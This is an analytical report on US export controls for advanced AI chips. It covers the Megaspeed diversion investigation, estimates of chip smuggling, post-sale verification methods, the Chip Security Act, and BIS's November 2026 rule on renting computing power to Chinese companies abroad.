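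Washington must also be willing to refuse sales. In June the Commerce Department held off on adding DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Reuters sources cited in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Supporters of conditional sales argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that restrictions help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). But Beijing limited H200 imports even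 after Washington allowed them, so it was protecting that market anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* finds no sign that the sales have changed China's drive to replace American chips.

Licensing has given BIS the names of buyers, descriptions of their customer checks and an idea of how many chips Chinese companies want, none of which smugglers would provide. However, much of this information concerns chips that would not be in China without the licences, and BIS has limited means of checking it.

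The sales also raise money. A 25 per cent tariff on $2.4 billion would bring in $600 million for the quarter, if it applied to the full sale price.

The main argument against the sales is that they give Chinese developers more computing power to train advanced models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, opposes selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. He and Huang both have a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them. The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that the H200 helps ease Chinese companies' shortage of computing power in the short term, and considers the licence conditions hard to audit or enforce once the chips are in China.

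Nvidia's decision to stop shipping weakened the conditions further. Buyers that already have H200s must still keep barred users off them, but while shipments are stopped, BIS cannot punish a breach by withholding the next delivery.

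## Megaspeed: a chip buyer suspected of passing chips on

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that buys servers with Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Since 2024, US investigators have been trying to find out whether it also sent chips to China. Megaspeed denies breaking the rules, and prosecutors have not charged it. Sellers apparently didn't need a licence to supply Megaspeed before November 2026, so BIS did not get the promises about end users that it got for licensed H200s.

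### What Megaspeed bought, and for whom

Megaspeed is a spin-off of the Chinese company 7Road, according to Sen. Cotton's office (2025). It was founded in 2023, and Nvidia approved it as a customer within four days, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) puts its purchases above $4 billion. Bloomberg's review of trade records put them at about $4.6 billion, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

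As a Singapore-based spin-off, Megaspeed would pass BIS's headquarters test unless it still had a parent company in a restricted country. Singapore's government has described Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who was chief executive until 2025, as one of Megaspeed's key controllers. Published accounts do not establish who ultimately owned the company.

Much of the hardware was for Alibaba. Reuters obtained documents recording $13.3 billion of contracts with Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, and others, according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*. The documents list a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both work out at about $3.45 million a system, so the deposit may have covered the full price. If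 it did, Alibaba was paying for equipment that BIS would probably have refused to license to it, while Megaspeed remained the owner.

That arrangement could still have been legal, because renting out a chip abroad was not an export. Shipping the same chip to China without a licence would have been a crime. The documents do not identify the end users or show that any hardware went to China.

### The investigation

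In September 2024 a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia to look into the scale of its purchases. The Arabic article *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that some Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes. US officials worried that Megaspeed might ship the boxed equipment elsewhere after the inspection and suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence.

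The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) reports the Commerce and Justice departments' own chronology, which they gave in a joint statement in November 2026. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, US agents and Singapore officials made an on-site check and interviewed Huang. Nvidia also put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

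The New York Times described a less orderly handover, reporting that it came after Nvidia's general counsel approached Commerce officials. A person familiar with the BIS investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened.

Nvidia hardware continued to reach the group after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary received more than $800 million of Nvidia equipment, mostly with Blackwell chips, according to shipping records reviewed by The New York Times. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* adds that Nvidia has not explained the shipments and says its block remains in place. The equipment may have come through server makers or distributors, in which case the block stopped only direct sales. About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on global trade compliance.

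Two later discoveries have added to the suspicion:

- **Indonesia.** Early in 2026, Indonesian police searched the local subsidiary's premises at the FBI's request and found unused server racks but no graphics processors. The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) relies on one unnamed official, who alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone through Indonesia and much of it on to China. Empty racks are also what a data centre looks like before its chips arrive, although shipping records show that the subsidiary had imported H100s.
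- **Shanghai.** In November 2026 Bloomberg found loan documents listing a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed. The company that pledged the rack as collateral calls itself a Megaspeed service provider, but Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had sent the rack there. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that the rack's manufacturer, Gigabyte of Taiwan, declined to say who first bought it.

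Megaspeed said in December 2025 that inspections and reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. None of the three has publicly confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), told House lawmakers in December 2026 that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, though Nvidia has a large stake in that being true.

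The evidence so far establishes that Megaspeed bought on a very large scale, had Chinese customers and received equipment after Nvidia had blocked it, but it does not show that Megaspeed moved any chips into China.

### The dispute over the Entity List

BIS can put a company on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It does not need proof of a violation. Several US agencies thought Megaspeed met that standard long before BIS listed it.

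Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television on 13 November 2026 that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured a listing for months. "Commerce has the pen," he added. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about it at the White House on 5 November, and that Lutnick had promised to look into it. The Commerce Department denied that the conversation took place.

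Curi and Caputo's sources said that Lutnick had resisted a listing because it might escalate the trade war with China. The department reportedly held off on listing DeepSeek in June for a similar reason. Trump later backed Lutnick.

On 23 November BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia, including Apex. These were its first additions to the list since October 2025, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, the weakest of the available grounds. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said it had never diverted restricted chips.

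BIS will presume that any application for a licence to supply the seven companies should be denied. Chris McGuire, the former official who had raised doubts about the foundry rule, noticed that BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which brings more foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction. He argued that the listing would therefore have almost no effect on Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS rejected this argument. BIS seems to be right, because the foreign direct product rule already covers those chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* concludes that the omission matters mainly for weaker processors and networking equipment.

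The harm from the delay went beyond one company. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) notes that procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer of the relevant companies. In Megaspeed's case, the $800 million of equipment arrived in Malaysia while the agencies were still arguing.

### Whose law applies in Singapore and Malaysia

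Most of the conduct under investigation took place outside the United States. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but that a criminal case requires an indictment and then extradition. Without the local government's cooperation, investigators may also be unable to see company records or inspect a site.

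Singapore cooperates with US checks but does not enforce US export rules. Its government told parliament in February 2025 that it had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expected companies to take them into account, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*. Singapore's own law on strategic goods follows the multilateral regimes.

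Singapore is also limited by where the chips are delivered. About 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue was billed there at the time, but products delivered there made up less than 1 per cent. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that some of Megaspeed's chips had never entered the country, as ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026) reports. Singapore had asked Washington for information to help identify the end users, and Wong said that "not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

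Singapore's police can still act when somebody lies to a supplier, because such a lie can be an offence there whatever US law requires. In a separate case in February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly making false statements about who would receive servers, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. The declarations that sellers collect for US purposes can therefore support a local prosecution, but they are less useful against a buyer who told the truth at the time and resold the chips later.

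In the Megaspeed case, police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang committed offences over suspected false declarations, but warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 10 November 2026 that his ministry had no evidence that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had broken Malaysian law. The ministry had not opened an investigation, and a breach of US export rules need not break Malaysian law, so his statement did not clear the company. After the US listing, the ministry said it would advise data-centre operators not to provide infrastructure, space or services to the seven companies. That could hurt Megaspeed more than the listing, which stops only future sales.

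### How many chips have been diverted

Published estimates of the restricted chips that have reached China differ by roughly a factor of ten. US officials put the number at about 25,000 in July 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). Experts cited by The New York Times that October thought smugglers had moved perhaps hundreds of thousands.

The lower figure looks too low. A March 2026 letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee cites a Financial Times estimate that China obtained at least $1 billion of advanced AI processors in the three months after the United States tightened its controls in 2025. At the unofficial price of an H200 late that year, about $37,500, that sum would buy

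$1,000,000,000 ÷ $37,500 ≈ 27,000 chips.

One quarter's trade would then have exceeded the officials' total for nearly three years. If the chips were newer and more expensive, there would be fewer of them, but the gap would still be hard to explain.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with ties to the server maker Super Micro with diverting $510 million worth of servers to China. A senator's office said at least eight Chinese networks had each handled more than $100 million of transactions, according to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Higher prices in China create the incentive. In October 2026, a machine with Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $600,000 internationally and about $2.8 million in China, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*.

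Criminal cases are firmer evidence than estimates, but they cover only the trade that investigators find. The Texas company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025), and the authorities seized $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. The Super Micro case is about ten times larger, but the allegations in it are still unproven.

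Megaspeed's reported purchases are worth about nine times as much as the servers in the Super Micro case. Counting them as smuggled would greatly increase any estimate of smuggling, and there is no good reason to do so yet. Chips that Megaspeed installed in Malaysia and rented to Alibaba were not diverted in this sense, because they stayed where the seller thought they were.

### Checking on chips after the sale

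Avellar and Grunewald compare ways of checking on exported chips that could be in place within about a year, and they rate the main ones as follows.

| Check | What it could detect | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing sales and shipping documents | Deliveries that do not match the declared buyer or destination | Low |
| On-site inspection | Missing chips, altered labels or equipment that does not work | High |
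| Video inspection | Missing chips, though a dishonest operator can stage the picture | Medium |
| Short-notice request to return a particular chip | A buyer who no longer has the chip | High |
| Location check based on response times | A working chip outside its approved area | High |
| Stricter customer checks before sale | Hidden owners and links to barred companies | Medium |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | An order that the buyer's business does not explain | Low |

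The location check relies on how fast signals can travel. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a request and times the reply, which the chip authenticates so that another machine cannot answer for it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. Its owner could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away.

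The method works only when the chip is switched on and connected. It could have exposed the Blackwell rack in Shanghai if the rack had been online, but it would have revealed little about the boxed equipment that worried US officials in Malaysia. A request to return a particular chip would have been more useful there. A rented chip would pass every location check because it never moves, so only audits of cloud usage could show who was using it.

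When BIS inspects a site, it often has no record of what should be there. Its export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it should have now. The Super Micro indictment alleges that the defendants deceived inspectors during a visit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, since its own staff cannot cover the volume of exports, but no such system exists yet.

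Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require chip buyers outside the United States to use software that identifies the location of their AI servers. Earlier that year its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, had called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives had privately told Representative Bill Foster that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, but the November announcement supports his account.

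### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Under the committee's text, the Commerce Secretary would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad or change hands there. The mechanism would have to make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

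The definition is broad enough to include software, hardware and physical measures. Commerce could choose response-time checks, periodic audits or another method, and the bill does not require location tracking or remote shutdown. Commerce's choice would determine what the law could detect. An audit could find that chips were missing, for example, while a dishonest company's own attestation would reveal little. The Secretary could also waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

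Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound because the committee's text does not require short notice. Commerce could add that requirement. The text also seems to exclude chips that are already abroad and stay with their current owners. If so, it would not cover most of the chips Megaspeed has bought.

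The bill is not yet law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill with few changes, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the past half century, so the measure is likely to become law.

A separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. It passed the Senate in 2026 and still needs a vote in the House. An employee may know about a resale that location checks would miss, such as one agreed before the chips are unpacked.

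### Nvidia's 51 per cent condition

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia began telling data-centre customers that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report. This commercial condition reportedly applies worldwide, but only to future contracts. Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally, and there appears to be no official document, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

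Operators would have to work out how much of their business comes from Chinese customers, which some may never have done. If they reported this honestly, Nvidia could spot a company that exists mainly to serve Chinese customers and refuse to supply it again.

The condition would do little to reveal smuggling, because a share of revenue doesn't show where the chips are. It would also allow a lot of Chinese use. If revenue was proportional to chips, an operator with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and comply, while one with 1,000 chips would fail if it rented them 600. The condition limits an operator's dependence on Chinese customers, but US officials are more concerned with the total computing power those customers get.

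## The November 2026 US rule on renting chips abroad

Since 19 November 2026, a seller has needed a US licence to supply AI chips to a foreign data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The data centre may need a licence too, even for chips it bought years ago. Before then, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia or Japan, and the usual view in Washington was that this was legal.

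### Why renting was outside export control

BIS had long advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing power. It reasoned that "the service provider is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The headquarters test of October 2023 did not clearly change this. It required a licence for chips "for an entity" based in a restricted country, or whose ultimate parent was based there, but BIS did not expressly say that the test covered renting (National Law Review, 2026). The AI Diffusion Rule might have limited some rentals, but BIS never enforced it.

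Chinese companies made heavy use of the gap. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity under five- to seven-year contracts. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries.

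Some analysts doubt that individual customers rent enough chips to matter. Tan writes that INF Tech's 2,300 rented Blackwell chips could adapt a frontier model but were "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. They are too few only for the largest models. If the chips are B200s, each with a TPP of 36,000, they can do about 5.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> 16-bit operations a second. At peak speed, they would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about 22 days. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 34 days at peak speed.

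Tan argues that BIS could have restricted rentals earlier by writing conditions into chip export licences. But sales to Malaysian-owned data centres usually needed no licence, so BIS often had nothing to attach a condition to.

There were also reasons to leave the gap open. US intelligence agencies can collect information from American cloud providers about foreign customers, so rentals may have given them a view of Chinese AI development. Once the United States imposed a ban, it could no longer use the threat of one as leverage. And when BIS extended its blacklist to subsidiaries in 2025, China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths, which American defence companies need. The argument for closing the gap was that the United States refused to sell China a chip because of what the chip could do, yet let Chinese companies use the same chip over a network.

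### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to close the gap through legislation. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024 as part of a package of bills on China, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version in 2025. According to Global News, Lawler told Congress that existing "physical export controls" let China "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed the new bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not passed it.

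The bill would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for BIS's regulations, to cover remote access. BIS could then require cloud providers in the United States and abroad to verify their customers, and could punish providers that didn't. BIS would still have to write the rules, so the bill would not ban any rental by itself.

BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently believing it needed the extra authority, according to WilmerHale. In November it issued the rule without the bill. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is odd, because BIS belongs to the Commerce Department. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised Commerce on television for moving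 slowly against Megaspeed.

Rush Doshi, who handled China policy on President Biden's National Security Council, attributed the rule to the controversy over Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November over his relationship with Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, and returned later that month. The controversy may explain the timing, but officials could hardly have drafted a 132-page rule in the few days after he resigned.

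### How much rented computing power needs a licence

The new control applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of AI chips, and of servers containing them, anywhere outside the United States. A licence is necessary if the supplier knows that the hardware is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million *aggregate TPP* to or for companies that fall under the headquarters test. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips to which those companies have access. For the H100,

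12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96,

so a data centre can rent 757 of them to Chinese companies without a licence, but not 758. National Law Review worked out the equivalents for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
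| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is low for an AI data centre. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power every year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS advised sellers to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 95 servers with eight H100s each are enough to cross the new threshold, and they draw just under 1 megawatt. Tencent's contract in Japan comes to 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold, and INF Tech's in Indonesia comes to about 83 million.

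An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips across its own network. BIS adds up the capacity of *linked data centres*, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents a Shenzhen company 400 H100s at one site and 400 at another. Each site provides 6.33 million TPP, which is well below the threshold. If the two sites are linked, the total is

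800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600,

and the operator's supplier needs a licence. If the customer takes only 757 chips across both sites, the total is 11,984,824 and the supplier doesn't need one.

Large cloud companies routinely move work between sites, so BIS may treat much of a provider's foreign network as one data centre. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That is sensible compliance advice, but by the same reasoning an operator with two genuinely separate sites could supply 757 chips at each.

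Law firms differ on how to count computing power when several Chinese companies use the same data centre. According to WilmerHale, BIS adds together the access that all of them receive. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to computing power for a single company. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at the same site, the supplier needs a licence under WilmerHale's reading but not under Katten's. The control uses the plural "companies", which favours WilmerHale's reading.

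BIS will review applications case by case. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia that wants to buy H100s still faces a presumption of denial, so the United States is more willing to let Chinese companies rent chips than own them. One reason is that a Malaysian owner can cut off a customer, and BIS can insist that it does.

### Finding out who the customers are

A chip seller usually does not know who rents the chips, which is risky under the rule. To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, the seller must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover both ownership and control by anyone in a restricted country, because BIS wants to stop companies avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

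If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use. The seller can rebut the presumption but must resolve the doubt before shipping. Under the older rules, a seller who heard nothing suspicious could often go ahead.

Sellers must also consider what customers do with the computing power. In the rule's preamble, BIS says the control applies when a customer from outside China is training models for a Chinese company, taking part in their training or "providing SI models to" one, according to Holland & Knight. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The first two cases are easy to justify, because otherwise a Chinese developer could hire a Singapore company to rent the chips. Read literally, the third also applies to a French developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Sweden and licenses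 its model to a bank in Shanghai, even if the bank is one of hundreds of customers. Neither the data centre operator nor the chip seller would ordinarily know about that contract.

Many operators lack the information that sellers now need. Malaysia's trade ministry has no details from data centres about their Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, said operators never had to disclose their customers and most are bound by confidentiality agreements. Co-location operators know even less, because the servers belong to someone else. An operator with no Chinese customers could therefore fail to satisfy its supplier.

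### Obligations after the chips arrive

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Japanese operator buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company. The chips have not moved, but BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence. The same applies to someone who bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. Suppliers who ship without a licence must tell recipients about this requirement.

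US export controls often exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of American parts. BIS has withdrawn that exemption for anyone who knows of a prohibited use, so they cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into another product.

BIS set a separate deadline for data centres that were already supplying more than the threshold when it published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or they will "face future export restrictions". The deadline also appears to apply to Chinese-owned data centres abroad that serve their own parent companies. In May BIS had allowed legitimate operators to keep using their chips until further notice, and the new deadline may end that permission.

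An executive at a cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for the licence, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The 90 days also have to cover both the application and BIS's review.

### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted computing power for *commercial recommender systems*, meaning tools whose only purpose and only use is to rank, filter or recommend things such as products or videos to users. It sees no comparable security threat in these tools. ByteDance is an obvious beneficiary because its TikTok app depends on choosing which video to show next. The exemption does not cover any system that generates text, images, video or software, so ByteDance could not use it for chips that also run a chatbot.

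The supplier must report to BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier made. Katten warns that the rule may be inconsistent. In the preamble, BIS says operators that already serve recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence, which would defeat the exemption. Katten advises companies to confirm the exemption is available before relying on it.

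The larger difficulty is that the same H100 can rank videos or train a language model. BIS can check the supplier's report against the customer's business, but a company like ByteDance needs chips for both. Someone would have to monitor the chips to know which they were being used for, and nobody has shown that monitoring software can detect a disguised training run.

### Licences for five countries

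BIS added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil that depends only on the destination. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur that wants one server with eight H100s now needs a supplier with an export licence, even if the hospital has never had a Chinese customer. BIS will consider each country's export controls and its cooperation with US enforcement, so a legitimate buyer's chances of getting the chips depend partly on its government.

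American buyers and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt, but their suppliers must file monthly reports that identify the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The reports should help inspectors abroad, who have had trouble knowing what equipment to expect at a site.

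American cloud companies still have to comply with the rental control. Microsoft can import chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one if it will rent more than 12 million TPP of those chips to Alibaba.

BIS also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system. It may also put the companies involved on the Entity List. These threats are a way to address a basic weakness of the rule, which is that no foreign government has to enforce it.

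### Rentals that still need no licence

A Chinese company can still rent any number of chips in the United States, because chips in data centres there have not left the country. Tan warned in May that a rule limited to foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to look for chips in US ones. Tan suspects they had preferred to rent in other countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

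Outside the United States, a company can rent from several providers. If it took 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, it would have 7,000 chips with 111 million TPP, more than nine times the threshold, and no single operator would exceed it. This would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the links between sites are slow. It would work much better for running finished models, which can answer different requests at different sites. If the customer connected the sites itself, BIS might consider them linked, but the operators might never find out. A customer could also hide behind shell companies or disguise its location.

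Even a single rental below the threshold could be enough to train a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model within a year or so. At peak speed, 757 H100s would reach that total in about 155 days, though real training is slower. The threshold limits a customer's computing speed, not its total computing. Renting 757 H100s for a year therefore needs no licence, while renting 7,000 for a week does, although the year-long rental provides more than five times as much computing.

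Such a customer could then take the trained model back to its own country. In the same document, BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's control on trained model weights. A company in Hangzhou that buys licensed H200s may share the weights it trains on them only with users it has disclosed to BIS. That condition would not apply if the company instead rented 757 H200s in Malaysia.

The last group consists of operators that don't need more American chips. A data centre that is already full, with a seven-year contract to serve a Chinese company, has little reason to fear a ban on future purchases. If it ignores the February deadline, BIS can impose the ban, but that won't interrupt the service. BIS has a stronger case against an operator that begins a prohibited rental after 19 November, because that is an unlicensed transfer, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no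 American business.

There are probably few such operators, at least among the larger ones. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and a data centre that cannot buy Nvidia's next model will find it hard to attract customers. Operators also need replacement parts and loans. Katten advises lenders to check whether data centres comply with the rule and to make breaches a ground for default, which could put more immediate pressure on an operator than anything BIS does.

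### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS presents the rule as a control on hardware, which the 2018 act plainly allows. BIS has long required licences for goods that a seller knows will go to a forbidden use, and supplying computing power to Chinese companies is now one such use. On this view, BIS only blocks chips from going to data centres that will rent them out in this way, and does not regulate the rental itself.

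That argument is strong for a sale after 19 November. It is weaker for an operator that bought its chips earlier and then changes its customers, since nothing crosses a border or changes owner. BIS relies here on the definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use. But the operator rents out computing power both before and after the change, so a court would have to accept that the customer's nationality changes the use of the chip. WilmerHale sees this as an attempt to regulate a service that non-American companies provide, contrary to BIS's earlier guidance, and finds it unclear whether the statute supports every part of the rule.

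The 90-day deadline is the hardest part of the rule to defend. A data centre that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 has not changed anything, so BIS cannot easily point to a new transfer. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition these licences would lift. This may be why the penalty is future export restrictions, which BIS can impose without authority over the rental itself.

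Critics can also cite the Remote Access Security Act. BIS asked Congress for this authority and the House voted to grant it, but the Senate has not yet agreed. Judges may well ask why BIS wanted a new law if the old one was enough. BIS can reply that the bill would go further than the rule, because it would also cover data centres inside the United States.

The second dispute is over whether BIS's 2023 headquarters test already covered some rentals. BIS now says it always did, because "for an entity" included exports on a Chinese company's behalf. According to the preamble, an export was on a Chinese company's behalf if the company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS says that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure".

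This older test and the new one can give opposite answers. In the following cases, one Chinese company is the only Chinese customer:

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | Over half of the capacity? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | Yes | No (0.95 million) |
| 1,200 | 800 | Yes | Yes (12.67 million) |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | No | Yes (63.3 million) |

On BIS's reading, therefore, a seller could have broken the 2023 rule by knowingly supplying the first data centre, which is too small for the new control to cover. Supplying the third data centre, which rents out far more, would have been lawful until November.

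If a Chinese company pays for servers that a Singapore company nominally buys, BIS can reasonably argue that the Singapore company bought them "for" the Chinese one. BIS could try this argument on Megaspeed's suppliers if they knew about Alibaba's $2.12 billion deposit with Megaspeed and if the deposit covered the full price of the equipment, as the amount suggests.

The argument about renters is much less convincing. BIS had told the public that providing computing power was outside its regulations, and a company that relied on this could not have guessed the 50 per cent limit. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past rentals "contestable", and National Law Review ridicules them as a retroactive ban that nobody noticed for three years.

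Companies still have to decide whether to disclose old sales. Disclosure may earn leniency, but it means reporting as a violation a sale the company thought was lawful. A company that stays silent is betting that BIS would lose the argument in court. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing anything.

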